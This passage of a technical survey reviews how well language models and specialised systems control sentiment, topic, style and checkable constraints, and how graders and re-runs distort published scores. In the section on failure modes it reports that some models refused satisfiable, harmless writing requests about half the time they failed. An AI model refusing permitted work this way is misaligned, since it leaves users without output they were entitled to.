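| Politeness (clarity) | 0.78 → 0.62 | 0.97 → 0.72 | 0.94 → 0.84 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.88 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.86 | 0.98 → 0.92 |
| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.69 → 0.42 | 0.97 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.86 |

Control over every attribute got worse, but by very different amounts. Llama lost more than half its control over humour, while Qwen lost little. Random changes in the partner attribute don't explain the whole drop, because Llama's correlation for humour in stories fell from 0.81 to 0.36 even when persuasiveness stayed at one level. The drop for clarity is weaker evidence of interference, since Llama could barely control clarity alone. The models were small, and larger ones may handle pairs better. The correlations measure only whether the levels come out in the right order, so a model could score 1 while making every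 text too funny.

### Attributes that occur together in training data

A classifier can link attributes that have no necessary connection. Suppose 90 of 100 positive training texts are about sport, but only 10 of 100 negative ones are. A sentiment classifier that used only the topic would be right 90% of the time on these texts. If a user asked for a negative sports report, guiding generation with this classifier would make the text less likely to be about sport.

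*Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (2024) finds that such imbalances significantly affect combined control. Its method, MAGIC, compensates during training by creating artificial internal representations of the attribute combinations that are scarce in the data. MAGIC outperformed earlier methods on both balanced and imbalanced data, so its benefit wasn't limited to correcting imbalance.

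The same entanglement can appear inside the generator. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, steered four diffusion language models towards a positive tone, sport as a topic, and a more formal or informal style, separately and together. They used only the top 20 sparse autoencoder features linked to each attribute because lower-ranked features increasingly affected other attributes, as when a feature for positive sentiment also changed formality.

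Different attributes settle at different stages of a diffusion model's generation, so timing also matters. In MDLM, one of the four models, topic features reached half their final change after 2% of the steps and sentiment features after 23%. A constant push therefore keeps acting on the topic long after it has settled. Zhou and colleagues instead vary the strength of the push in proportion to how much each attribute's features normally grow at each stage.

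The table shows results with this variable push. Confidence is the average classifier score for each requested attribute, and a language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Model | Confidence, one attribute | Confidence, two or three | Fluency, no steering | Fluency, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.1% | 78.0% | 2.32 | 2.01 |
| SEDD | 89.1% | 88.6% | 2.23 | 2.11 |
| LLaDA | 84.8% | 76.5% | 3.56 | 2.75 |
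| DREAM | 98.8% | 95.8% | 3.75 | 1.34 |

In combined steering on MDLM, a constant push gave about the same confidence (75.8%) as a variable one, but perplexity was higher (85.5 versus 70.7). The constant push also shifted untargeted attributes by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 33 for the variable push. On DREAM, confidence was high but the writing was very poor, and the constant push gave slightly more fluent text. DREAM settles all its attributes near the end of generation, so there is little to gain from varying the push over time.

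These confidence figures are averages over attributes, so they don't measure how often a text has all the intended attributes at once. If each of three attributes appeared in 78% of texts, the share with all three could be anywhere from 34% to 78%.

### Longer lists of compatible instructions

Long lists of instructions cause failures even when the instructions don't conflict. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. As the number of instructions grew, joint success (following all of them at once) fell much faster than the success rate for individual instructions. A simple statistical model using only the number of instructions, fitted to lists of up to nine, predicted joint success on lists of ten with an average error of 3 percentage points.

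Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, extended this approach to 36 checkable constraints and 15 models. The constraints included bans on a letter or word, exact word counts and sentences in alphabetical order. A program drew compatible sets of 1 to 12 constraints, and code checked each answer. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of individual constraints met and the smallest number of constraints at which joint success fell below half.

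| Model | One constraint | Four | Eight | Twelve | Joint success below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

With three constraints or fewer, 12 of the 15 models satisfied all constraints at once less than half the time. Success rates fell from their initial level twice as fast for structural constraints as for lexical ones. Models avoided a forbidden word in 89.7% of all checks and included required words in 80.1%, but they rarely hit an exact word or character count.

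The models also failed in different ways. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a satisfiable request, about half the time it was because they refused it. The Llama models almost never refused, but broke some of the constraints. Gemini and DeepSeek often left out the tags meant to mark the final answer, so the checker scored their reasoning as part of the text and many constraints failed together.

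Some of the differences in the table come from the test's limit on output length, which didn't give every model room to finish. Claude 4.7 Opus had four times the token limit of the other models, and with the standard limit it would have ranked tenth instead of second. With a higher limit, DeepSeek's joint success fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

### Is there a phase transition?

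On average, the models met a single constraint 70.7% of the time. If they met every constraint independently at that rate, joint success would be 0.707⁸ ≈ 6.2% for eight constraints and 1.6% for twelve. The measured figures were 5.7% and 1.4%. Vasileva calls this collapse in joint success a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change at a threshold, but multiplying the individual success rates predicts almost the same results without any threshold.

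Vasileva fits joint success with a smooth exponential curve, in which each added constraint removes roughly the same proportion of the remaining successes. Fifty per cent is a useful cut-off for a developer, but the curve has no break there. Vasileva also acknowledges that multiplying the success rates for individual constraints can produce this decline on its own.

However, the close match is partly luck. Individual constraints became harder to meet in longer lists, and with eight constraints the average success rate for each was only 40.7%. Raising that rate to the eighth power predicts a joint success rate of 0.08%, about 70 times too low. The failures must therefore have clustered in some answers, leaving others with none.

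Differences between models explain some of the clustering. At eight constraints, raising each model's success rate on individual constraints to the eighth power and averaging across models gives about 1.5%, still well below 5.7%. The rest must come from clustering within each model's answers. At six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual constraints. If these successes were independent, it would have met all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. Refusals and missing answer tags can make many constraints fail at once, as can a wrong sentence count, since several constraints depend on it.

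Even a weak correlation between failures can greatly raise the chance that a text passes all eight tests. Vasileva calls the failures nearly independent because the average correlation between pairs was only 0.067. But in a standard statistical model where every pair of outcomes has that correlation, an individual success rate of 40.7% gives a joint success rate of about 0.5%, six times what it would be if the outcomes were independent.

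The paper also reports that models beat its independence prediction by 26 percentage points with just one constraint, where the gain can't come from combining constraints. The prediction was too low because it used success rates averaged over lists of all lengths, which are lower than the rates for a single constraint.

Clustering also makes retries less useful, because the same requests tended to fail each time. Giving three models five attempts at each request raised joint success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, while independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. In separate tests, asking models to plan first made no consistent difference, and asking them to check and revise their answers helped by 0 to 11.5 points.

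A more reliable remedy is to have a program enforce some of the requirements, for instance by masking tokens that would break JSON syntax or produce a banned word. If a program guarantees five of the ten requirements in the opening example without affecting the others, the chance of meeting all ten rises from 60% to 77%.

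## How control is measured and which results hold up

Researchers measure control with classifiers, fixed rules, human readers or judge models, which can give very different success rates for the same texts. Some published differences between methods come from how the texts were graded, and a few come from mistakes in running the systems.

### Four kinds of grader

For sentiment and topic, the usual measure is control effectiveness, the percentage of texts that a classifier assigns to the requested label. This makes it possible to score far more texts than people could read. Lorandi and Belz generated about 43,000 per system to test sentiment control. But the classifier's errors affect the score. One of Lorandi and Belz's classifiers recognised only 73% of positive Yelp reviews, so a system that imitated those reviews perfectly would score 73% on positive requests.

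Fixed rules work well for checking keywords, word counts and JSON, as long as the rule matches the request. If the request is for "around 100 words" but the rule requires at least 100, a good 98-word answer fails. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) warns that such mismatches make a benchmark less reliable.

Human readers can judge almost any attribute, but slowly. When Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on toxicity, three people rated each of 960 pairs of texts to make only four comparisons between systems. Judge models are faster but less dependable. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, checked a judge model against two experts on 250 responses. Its agreement was 0.82 with one expert and 0.83 with the other, compared with 0.94 between the two experts.

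A classifier used to steer text is unreliable for evaluating that text, because the steering method exploits the classifier's errors as well as its correct predictions. If a sentiment classifier gives its top score to any text that contains "masterpiece", a method guided by it will overuse the word. A second classifier trained on the same reviews may well give such text high scores too. In Madotto and colleagues' tests of PPLM, the steering classifier scored the replies far higher than an independent classifier did.

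### Twelve systems on the same test

Lorandi and Belz tried to compare systems on equal terms. Of 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, only 10 came with both released code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the rest, then added two widely used systems and two chat models, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B.

The systems continued the same openings from four datasets, three times each with different random seeds. Neutral web text supplied 5,000 of the 7,231 openings, so it dominates the averages. Three classifiers graded each attribute. The table gives their average, with the chat models' results for a plain prompt without examples. (Adding two examples lowered both models' scores.)

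| System | How it controls the text | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Learned prefix for each attribute | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup | Learned prefix, trained with a classifier | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | Small guide model | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon 40B | Prompt | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | Classifier gradients | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| BOLT | Learned changes to the logits | 63.6% | – |
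| CAT-PAW | Reweighting with variable strength | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| DExperts | Expert and anti-expert | 50.4% | – |
| CTRL | Control codes | – | 40.6% |
| Chance | | 50% | 25% |

Four systems scored between 90% and 93% on sentiment, and their order depends on the choice of classifiers. One of the three classifiers came from the researchers who built Prior CTG. GeDi scored 81.0% on that classifier, but 95.0% and 97.6% on the other two. On those two alone, GeDi leads with an average of 96.3%, ahead of Prior CTG at 92.8%.

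All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, so averaging their scores can't remove any bias they share. AG News uses the label "World" for international news, but the prompts gave only the label, so the chat models' low topic scores may partly reflect a vague request. "World" and "Business" were the hardest topics for every system except Prior CTG and GeDi.

Success rates for keyword control depend on whether a text must include all the requested keywords or only one. Each request listed four words, such as "meteor", "planet", "satellite" and "astronaut". C-BART, which builds its text around the keywords, included all four every time. Llama 2 used at least one keyword in 89.8% of texts but all four in only 27.6%. For BOLT, the figures were 99.0% and 26.7%.

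Combined control has a similar problem, because papers usually report the average accuracy across attributes rather than how often a text has all of them. Prior CTG produced the right sentiment in 85.5% of texts and the right topic in 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but only 53.9% of its texts had both. That is close to the 55.5% expected if the two were independent. In the study's results table, PPLM came second at 51.9% and Llama 2 third at 48.4%, although the study's text calls PPLM the best.

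### Original scores and re-run scores

For six of the systems, the original papers had used at least one of the same datasets, which allowed eight direct comparisons.

| System and attribute | Original paper | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
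| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.31, and five of the eight fell. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do.

The largest fall, for DExperts, almost certainly comes from a mistake in the re-run. The study's settings list DExperts' control strength, α, as 0, which switches the control off. Liu and colleagues set α to 3.2 to make text positive and −3.2 to make it negative.

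The 50.5% score also suggests this, because a model that ignores the request is right half the time on average, whatever its natural tone. If it writes positive text 70% of the time, it succeeds on 70% of positive requests and 30% of negative ones. The 50.5% is therefore the score of plain GPT-2 Large. Without this pair, the correlation between original and re-run scores rises to 0.74.

Multi CTG, a system for combining attributes, probably wasn't working. It produced the right sentiment in 50.1% of texts, the right topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%, almost exactly the rates expected by chance.

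Some of the increases are doubtful too. PPLM and CAT-PAW had no settings that matched "World", "Sports" or "Business", so their topic scores probably cover only science and technology, the easiest topic for every system. That could explain much of CAT-PAW's apparent improvement on topic, and it makes both systems look better than they should in the main table. PPLM's small gain on sentiment could be due to chance, because that comparison used only 35 openings.

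The falls of 2 to 15 points for Prior CTG, DisCup and BOLT are more believable, and suggest that the single classifier in each original paper gave somewhat inflated scores. Even so, Prior CTG and DisCup control sentiment well on these datasets according to three classifiers.

That success doesn't carry over to every test. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) quotes earlier results on restaurant reviews, where each system had to control sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense in combinations missing from its training data. Prior CTG produced the right sentiment in 63.6% of texts, PPLM in 50.0%, which is chance level, and CTRL in 87.9%. The systems were retrained for that benchmark and had a harder task, so these figures don't contradict the re-run, but they show how much a ranking depends on the test.

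### Why perplexity and SLOR disagree

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity. If a separate language model gives a text x of n tokens the probability p(x), its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) · log p(x))

Lower values are better, but the measure penalises unusual vocabulary even when the writing is good. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for it by comparing each token's probability in context with its probability out of context:

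SLOR = (1/n) · [log p(x) − log u(x)]

Here u(x) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without any context, and higher values are better.

Suppose "It was very good" has an average log probability per token of −2 in context and −5 without it, while a sentence about an astronomer's spectrometer has −3.5 and −9. The first sentence scores better on perplexity (7 against 33), but the second scores better on SLOR, the difference between the two averages (5.5 against 3), because context makes its rare words much more likely.

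Lorandi and Belz used GPT-2 XL and BLOOM to calculate both perplexity and SLOR. The two scales run in opposite directions, so a strong negative correlation means that the measures agree. For sentiment control, the correlation was −0.07 across all systems, but −0.98 without the chat models. The seven specialised systems rank in the same order on both measures, except that Prior CTG and DExperts swap places. Falcon, with a plain prompt, came 11th of 13 on perplexity but 5th on SLOR.

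They attribute the difference to SLOR's correction for rare words, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Falcon's words would have to be about 50 times rarer on average than those of the specialised systems. The formulas imply that SLOR plus the log of perplexity equals the average rarity of the words on a log scale, and that sum is about 16 for each specialised system and 20 for Falcon.

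A few extreme texts are a more likely cause. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 200,000, the average is about 2,020. SLOR uses logarithms, so a single bad text affects it far less. Falcon's average of 1,911 may therefore be a poor measure of its typical output, and a median would have been more informative.

Neither perplexity nor SLOR detects dull repetition. In the topic test, CTRL had the best perplexity (17.9) and SLOR (15.0), but only 8.5% of its three-token sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems. This share is called distinct-3, and distinct-1 and distinct-2 are the equivalent shares for single tokens and pairs.

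A weakness of distinct-n is that it falls as the collection grows, because common words keep recurring. BOLT's distinct-1 score was 40.5% on the keyword task, while every other system scored below 11%. But BOLT took almost five minutes per text on this task, so the researchers ran it on only 35 openings. On the sentiment task, where they ran it on the full set of openings, it scored 7.9%.

Fluency scores can be circular as well. BOLT adjusts its text to be fluent according to GPT-2 Large, and it ranks first for sentiment on both perplexity and SLOR partly because GPT-2 Large is similar to the model used to compute those scores.

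### What newer prompted models can do

Lorandi and Belz also conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose chat models. Their results only partly support this, since Llama 2 came within two points of the best system on sentiment. Both chat models date from 2023, so the conclusion doesn't cover current models.

More recent evidence comes from instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. Its 541 prompts average about 1.5 constraints each, drawn from 25 types such as length, keywords and JSON format, and code checks every answer. As of June 2026, the highest score for an open model listed by LLM Stats was 95.0%, by Qwen3.5-27B.

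A high score on IFEval may partly reflect practice on its types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The paper introduced IFBench, which tests models on 58 new types. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), IFBench's 294 prompts include tasks such as counting, copying, and manipulating words and characters. The IFBench paper acknowledges that such requests can seem contrived, and that many constraints real users set are hard to check with code.

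Purpura and colleagues chose constraints closer to business writing. Seven models wrote marketing emails, reviews, memos and answers to customers' questions, with 1 to 20 constraints per prompt. The scores are success rates for individual constraints, averaged by category. The table shows four of the models.

| Category | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
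| Semantic (such as tone) | 95.9% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| Sentence length | 99.8% | 97.9% | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Business and legal | 89.6% | 92.8% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| Lexical | 86.9% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Formatting | 94.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 88.8% |

Models differed most in how well they followed formatting instructions. When told to put the body text in dashed lists, Llama 3.3 did so 98.6% of the time, Gemini 42.2% and a small DeepSeek model 7.0%. Every model had difficulty writing at a required reading level, with success rates from 42% to 81%.

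The semantic scores are weaker evidence of control than they appear. A judge model rated each text from 0 to 10, and a 5, defined as "neutral", counted as success. Some constraints, such as having a clear purpose and avoiding contradictions, ask for things a competent model would probably do anyway. The same models were not tested without constraints, so the scores measure how often the text had the property but not how much the instruction helped.

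Some of the coded checks were lenient too. A text with half the required keywords passed, and so did one in which half the sentences stayed within the length limit. JSON with a minor syntax error received partial credit, which could be enough to pass, although most software would reject the file. The keyword scores of 88% to 99% therefore aren't comparable with Llama 2's 27.6% for including all four words. Even the newer models do less well on Vasileva's stricter tests, which count only complete success.

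None of these benchmarks tests GeDi, Prior CTG or C-BART on the same prompts. Llama 2 already came close to the specialised systems on sentiment, so current chat models probably match them, and would surely do better on topic with a clearer prompt. C-BART's keyword result is different because a rule prevents the system from removing the keywords.

### When a classifier is satisfied by broken text

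Bing and Shao describe a failure in concept-bottleneck models that may not show up in ordinary scores at all. These models control a text through a short numerical code with a separate part for each attribute. During training, an encoder turns a real review into a code, small classifiers are trained to predict the attributes from the code, and a generator is trained to reconstruct the review from it.

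A user provides only a list of wanted attributes, not a review to encode, so the system must find a code another way. Classifier inversion starts with a rough guess and adjusts it over 50 steps until the small classifiers predict the wanted labels. Nothing in this procedure keeps the code similar to those the generator was trained on.

The adjustment reaches its goal, but the generator can't use the result. On restaurant reviews with four attributes, accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 46.9% across four base models, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. In one sample, a request for a negative review of a bar produced almost nothing except repetitions of "class" and "kids".

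Bing and Shao measured how far each code lay from the codes of real training reviews. Inverted codes had a distance of 3.3 to 3.7, compared with about 1.0 for codes from real reviews. Adding a penalty for this distance raised accuracy from 43.0% to 57.5% for GPT-2 and from 41.5% to 52.9% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. PPLM's penalty for moving away from the base model prevents a similar problem.

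A simpler remedy worked better, in which a small network learns the average code for each combination of attributes and supplies it directly. This raised accuracy to 67.7% and 81.7%. With a base model of the same size, however, the method scored 61.5% on combinations missing from the training data, below the 68.7% of the best published systems.

Several common checks did not detect the failure. Training metrics looked good throughout, and the system's internal classifiers predicted the correct attributes from the inverted code. The broken text also had the highest distinct-2 score, because nearly random words rarely form the same pair twice.

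Even an outside classifier can be wrong. In a simpler test with sentiment alone, one classifier gave the inverted texts 50.0% and another 91.6%, close to the 95.0% of an established system. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to a tendency to label degraded text positive, but this doesn't fit their own figures, since the classifier was also right on 83% of the negative requests. The degraded texts may have contained enough positive or negative words for one classifier to detect, without being readable reviews.

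A test with too few combinations can cause a similar error. One version of the restaurant test held back a single combination, a negative review of American food, written by a man in the present tense. The official classifiers tended to label nonsense as "negative", "male" and "present", so nonsense was usually scored as correct on three of the four attributes. The inverted Llama model averaged 64.2% on this combination, compared with 41.3% across the other 39.

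Perplexity did reveal the problem. In the sentiment test, it was 432 for the inverted texts and 17 for texts generated from real reviews' codes. Reading a few samples would also have revealed it. A judge model rated all 20 restaurant reviews written from the average codes as fluent, but none of the 20 inverted ones.
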